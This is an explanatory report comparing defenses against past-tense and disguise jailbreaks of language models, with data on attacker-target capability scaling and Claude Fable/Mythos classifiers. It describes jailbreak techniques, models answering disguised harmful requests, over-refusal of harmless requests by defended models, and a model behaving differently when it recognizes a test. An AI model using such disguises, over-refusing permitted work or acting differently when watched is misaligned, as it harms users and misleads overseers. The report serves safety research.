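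The researchers tried several other methods, including circuit breakers and RepBend, which both train a model's internal states away from those that lead to harmful answers. As a control, the team applied both stages of ASGuard to ten randomly chosen heads. The table lists most of the results for Llama, starting with the highest success rate.

| Method | Past-tense success rate | Hard harmless requests refused |
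|---|---|---|
| No change | 42% | 28.9% |
| DPO | 38% | 33.2% |
| Switching off the 11 heads | 29% | 34.7% |
| Multipliers on random heads | 25% | 43.3% |
| Fine-tuning with 5% refusals | 21% | 50.8% |
| Multipliers on the 11 heads | 13% | 66.2% |
| RepBend | 11% | 77.9% |
| ASGuard | 8% | 66.8% |
| ASGuard on random heads | 5% | 89.0% |
| Fine-tuning with 30% refusals | 3% | 80.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 84.8% |

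Most of these methods seem to follow the same trade-off, in which fewer attacks succeed but the model refuses more harmless requests. This resembles what Joad and colleagues found when they pushed models along different refusal directions. ASGuard does somewhat better than the methods nearest to it. With RepBend, for example, more attacks succeeded and the model also refused more harmless requests.

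ASGuard caused less over-refusal with the selected heads (66.8%) than with random heads (89.0%). Selecting the heads wasn't necessary to stop the attack, since ASGuard on random heads reached an even lower attack success rate of 5%. The advantage of selection is less clear for the multipliers alone. Applied to the selected heads, they stopped more attacks than when applied to random heads, but they also caused far more over-refusal.

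The paper's table doesn't support the abstract's description of ASGuard as "minimizing over refusal", taken literally. Over-refusal rose on the other three models as well as on Llama, from 12.9% to 70.5% on Qwen, 70.5% to 88.0% on Gemma and 43.5% to 69.2% on OLMo. Several other methods caused much less over-refusal. On Qwen, RepBend lowered the attack's success rate from 51% to 30% while over-refusal fell slightly to 12.2%, although the model also refused a few percent fewer of the toxic requests in another test.

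ASGuard brought the attack's success rate below 10% on three models, with less over-refusal on each than any other method that got below 10%. On Qwen, the only other method to do so was fine-tuning with 30% refusals, which stopped every attack but made the model refuse 98.5% of the hard harmless requests. On Gemma, the attack still succeeded 19% of the time after ASGuard. Fine-tuning with 5% refusals instead brought the rate to 0% with about the same over-refusal, but it cut the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 72.2 to 43.1, while ASGuard left the score unchanged.

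The paper's summary scores make the increase in over-refusal hard to see. One score averages three things: how much better the model became at refusing toxic requests, how little over-refusal increased, and how well the model kept its general knowledge. On Llama, ASGuard scored 71.8 out of 100 because good results on the other two parts offset the increase in over-refusal. Fine-tuning with 5% refusals scored 72.4. ASGuard came first overall only after the researchers averaged this score with the reduction in the attack's success rate. A company that cares more about over-refusal could reasonably prefer a different method.

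The comparison may also underrate ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama and Qwen, Park and colleagues used 1,000 training examples, so a 5% share meant about 50 refusals and 950 conversations. The best compromise in the GPT-3.5 experiment used 394 refusals and about 19,300 conversations. It cut the success rate by 50 points and raised over-refusal by three, though over-refusal was measured on an easier set of harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the balance. A fair test would give ordinary fine-tuning as much data as the GPT-3.5 experiment used, on the same models and the same hard requests.

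Repairing the tense failure also helped against two attacks not used in the repair. On the repaired Llama model, the success rate of GCG suffixes fell from 15% to 1%, and that of LogiBreak, which restates requests in formal logic, fell from 30% to 15%. This is some evidence that fixing one known weakness can help with others. But the repaired model also refuses many more harmless requests, so it would probably refuse more attacks of any kind. The improvement may therefore come more from general caution than from better recognition of harm.

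Using the harm signal directly may cause fewer refusals of harmless requests than training a model to refuse more often. In the tests by Hazimeh and colleagues, the classifier that cut the success rate of past-tense requests on LLaDA-8B from 50.3% to 8.6% left the refusal rate on harmless but alarming-looking requests at 12.2%. Zhao and colleagues built a similar detector from the harm signal in Qwen2. It caught 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past the model's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. These tests used different models and easier harmless requests than Park and colleagues did, so they don't show that such detectors would avoid the same trade-off. The LLaDA classifier also missed many attacks that disguise the request more thoroughly, and one that mixes text with gaps for the model to fill still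 succeeded 63% of the time.

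## Whether reasoning and greater capability make refusals more consistent

Nearly all the models in the 2024 tests began answering immediately, so the first few words largely determined whether they refused. A reasoning model writes out its thinking first, so it can restate the request in plain terms. If the model that declines bread recipes were asked how people baked rye bread in the 2010s, it could write that the user wants a working recipe, that its rules forbid recipes, and that the date changes nothing. The original wording should then matter less, because the model is judging its own restatement.

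OpenAI trains its reasoning models to do this with a method called deliberative alignment, which it described in December 2024. A model first receives a request and the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. A second model, which can also read the policy, grades the results. OpenAI keeps the good ones and fine-tunes the model on them with the policy text removed from the prompt, so the model has to recall the policy from training. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning, in which a grader with access to the policy supplies the reward.

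Ordinary refusal training gives a model examples of requests to refuse, and the model has to infer the rule. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the rule itself, which should help with wordings that the examples don't cover. OpenAI reported that in its own tests o1, its first reasoning model, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. Its tests also showed that safety training on plain English examples carried over well to requests in other languages and in encoded text.

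### The past tense and o1

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried their past-tense attack on o1-mini and o1-preview, OpenAI's first two o1 releases, using the same 100 requests and 20 attempts. The table compares these models with the two GPT-4o models.

| Model | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge | Future tense, Llama-3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 66% | 42% | 25% |
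| o1-mini | 84% | 50% | 45% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 65% | 61% | 47% |
| o1-preview | 78% | 50% | 56% | 42% |

According to the GPT-4 judge, reasoning made no difference for the smaller model and only a modest difference for the larger one. The stricter Llama-3 judge scored both o1 models about 15 points below their GPT-4o counterparts. With 100 requests, that gap is probably larger than chance would produce, but not by much.

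The judges disagreed partly because many of the answers counted as jailbreaks were of little use to an attacker. A model asked for a harmful article might give general advice on writing one instead, and models did not always supply a detailed recipe when asked for one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that reasoning mainly made the answers less informative and did little to make refusals more common. A less informative answer can still be an improvement, and OpenAI later rewarded safe partial answers when it trained GPT-5.

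The summaries of o1's reasoning that OpenAI shows users suggest where the model went wrong. In successful attacks, o1 typically flagged the request as possibly harmful, then treated the historical framing as a reason to answer, and sometimes gave more detail than it should have. In the bread example, it would recall the rule against recipes, classify a question about the 2010s as history, and list the quantities of flour and water. If the summaries are accurate, o1 identified the harm but misapplied the policy. But a summary may omit part of what produced the answer.

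OpenAI also used input filters to check requests before the o1 models answered them. On average, the filters blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The filters were therefore also sensitive to wording, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had not designed their requests to get past them.

The filters also make it hard to tell how well o1 refuses on its own. Direct requests succeeded only 2% or 3% of the time, but the filters blocked most of them. If each direct request was sent once and 22 of the 100 got through, two or three successes would mean the model answered roughly one in ten of the requests it received. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts for direct requests, so this is only a rough estimate.

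### Training a model to respond alike

Consistency training trains a model to respond to a disguised request as it does to the plain version. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They disguised harmful requests from HarmBench, for example by asking the model to play a role or by hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones. They kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

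The first version, which an earlier study introduced to counter other kinds of bias, works on the model's answers. Suppose the bread model refuses "Give me a recipe for rye bread" but gives the recipe when asked to play a boastful baker who never turns down a question. The researchers fine-tune it to respond to the baker prompt with the refusal it gave to the plain request. Nobody has to write new refusals, and if the company changes its policy, it can generate new examples from a model that follows the new one.

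The second version works on the model's internal states. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = average of ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h is the internal state of the model in training, and h₀ is the original model's state when given the plain request. The average covers every layer, but only the final tokens that both prompts share, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically.

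The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off. The first two columns of figures are attack success rates on two sets of harmful prompts, and the last two are refusals of harmless requests chosen because they look harmful.

| Training | ClearHarm attacks | WildGuardTest attacks | XSTest refusals | WildJailbreak refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
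| Matching internal states | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 12.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 16.3% | 36.2% |
| Matching answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |

Matching answers nearly eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, but the model refused harmless requests much more often on both tests. DPO had a similar effect, using the model's answers to the plain requests as the preferred answers and its answers to the disguised requests as the rejected ones. The harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 requests, so the exact increases are uncertain.

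The side effects varied by model. On Gemma 3 27B, matching answers reduced the ClearHarm rate from 76.4% to 11.0%. Refusals on XSTest stayed at 7.0%, but refusals on WildJailbreak rose from 2.9% to 10.6%. Irpan and colleagues deliberately left out examples of harmless requests that the model should answer, which developers normally include, and they expect that adding some would reduce the side effects. They also found settings for Gemini that led to fewer unnecessary refusals but gave less protection.

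The tests included types of jailbreak that the models had seen in training and types they had not, so the 2.9% doesn't show how well the training worked against new types alone. A prompted version of Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers. On difficult cases that the researchers had labeled, it agreed with them 91% of the time about whether an answer was unsafe and 79% of the time about whether the model had refused a harmless request.

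Most of these disguises add text around a request and leave the request intact. Consistency training could also pair direct requests with past-tense versions, but the method assumes that the difference between the two prompts is irrelevant. When a novelist asks about smuggling during Prohibition, the historical framing may be a good reason to answer, but a model trained to respond to both versions alike would refuse. The method also needs a correct response to the plain request. If a model answers a dangerous request when asked directly, consistency training can teach it to answer the disguised versions too, so the researchers removed such cases.

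### The gap between attacker and target

More capable models may also resist jailbreaks better because they understand what a user is trying to do. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They used four attacks, including PAIR and Crescendo, in which one language model writes jailbreak prompts for another. Safety-trained models tend to refuse to write such prompts, so the team first fine-tuned 22 open-weight models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals.

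Each of the 29 targets received Llama 2's safety system prompt. The attackers had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. The team recorded the success rate of the best attack for each attacker-target pair and measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

Attackers' success rates rose roughly in proportion to their exam scores. The most capable attacker scored about 62%. Success rates fell gradually as the targets' scores approached that level and rapidly once they passed it.

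To describe the pattern, the team converted every percentage p, written as a fraction, to a scale without upper or lower limits:

logit(p) = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

They then fitted a straight line for each target. With the median values across most of the targets, the line is:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If the attacker and target have the same score, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is about 31%. If the attacker scores 80% and the target scores 60%, the gap is 0.98 and the predicted success rate is 71%. Swapping their roles lowers the predicted rate to 8%.

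The best evidence for the relation comes from models not used to fit it. A curve fitted only to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models closely matched the success rates of attacks on leading reasoning models from OpenAI and Google. Those targets were all more capable than every attacker, so the comparison tests only the lower part of the curve.

The relation also means that a model's resistance can decline after release, even if the model doesn't change, as people gain access to better attackers. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out. A model's success as an attacker correlated more closely with its scores in subjects such as psychology than with those in science and engineering. The team suspects that persuasiveness matters, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure it directly.

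Four of the 29 targets, the three Llama 2 models and Llama-3 8B, resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted. The team thinks the likely explanations are Llama 2's tendency to refuse too much and Llama-3 8B's adversarial training. Safety training can therefore matter more than general capability. It may also explain part of the main trend, because the more capable targets were mostly newer and their developers had had more time to learn about jailbreaks. The study can't separate the effect of that experience from the effect of capability.

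The team also used the line to forecast human testers' success, treating a person as an attacker with a score of 89.8%. The forecast success rate is about 11% against a target that scores 95% and about 2% against one that scores 98%. At scores that high, a few mistakes in the exam's answer key could change the forecast severalfold. People also reuse a trick once they find one, while the four attacks start over with each request.

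In the past-tense attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo could write questions that worked on GPT-4o, a much more capable model, because people had already supplied the idea. Panfilov and colleagues cite past-tense framing as an example of a human-discovered strategy that transfers well between models but doesn't emerge naturally from automated attacks. Their relation therefore applies best to attackers that have to work out a persuasive prompt for themselves. It applies much less to a known trick that anyone can copy, or to random search and prefilling, which don't depend on persuasion.

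### Claude's own refusals in 2026

Tests of recent Claude models offer a partial check on whether greater capability improves refusals. Anthropic now releases its strongest model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

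The main extra safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the queries the safeguards caught. If a test on Fable produces no harmful answer, the reason could be the model's own refusal, a classifier or the substitute model. Tests on Mythos show more about the model itself.

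In its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called the model its most capable to date, but Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5. The safety instructions Anthropic adds on its own website improved its handling of harmful requests.

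An automated audit also found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, a model from July with weaker cybersecurity skills. Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 still responded harmlessly to harmful requests at a high rate, while refusing fewer harmless requests than most recent models. So the most capable model in this group did not have the most reliable refusals. These tests mostly concern ordinary harmful requests, so they don't show how Mythos 5.1 would respond to past-tense questions or the natural questions of Addepalli and colleagues.

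A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. The system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, an analysis of the model's internal states indicated that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The share for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. The audit covers many kinds of misbehavior, so the share could be different in tests of harmful requests.

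Results for Claude may not hold for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4, whose developers use their own training and safeguards. OpenAI's models had become harder to jailbreak by late 2025, when GPT-5.1 came out. Fang and colleagues' attacks succeeded less than half as often on GPT-5.1 as on GPT-4o. The two models differ in both safety training and capability, so the improvement could come from either.

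### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups when it trains Fable's classifiers. The groups range from prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, to benign uses, such as fixing a known flaw. Requests in the two middle groups can help both attackers and defenders. The classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

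The margin involves the same trade-off as refusal training, but Anthropic can adjust it without changing the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch and sometimes caught harmless requests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% two months after launch to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to act than those of Opus 5.

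Anthropic lists questions about historical vulnerabilities as a benign use, which is sensible because defenders learn from old flaws. But a classifier must then distinguish a question about history from a request for a working method phrased in the past tense, and OpenAI's filters for o1 often failed to do this in 2024. The cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or something similar. Other classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. Where none does, preventing harmful answers depends much more on the model's own refusals, and fraud was one of the subjects on which past-tense questions worked best.

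When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it judged the model's cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible to break. Within days, a jailbreak prompted US export controls that forced the company to withdraw the model. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure applies only to one known technique. R2D2 also did well against the suffixes it was trained on but failed against a prompt with a different structure.

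Anthropic has also proposed a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. It combines scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is rated 0, no matter how easy it is to use. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds a serious flaw in widely used software. The rating is higher if this happens in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, than today, when every scanner detects it.

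A past-tense question about malware would score high for ease of use and discovery because anyone can type one, but its rating would still be 0 if the answer gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak for Fable 5.1 at the top severity level, critical, but less severe ones may still exist.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Fable 5.2 had come out three weeks earlier. The decision suggests that Anthropic does not expect its next models to refuse reliably enough to make up for weaknesses in the filters.
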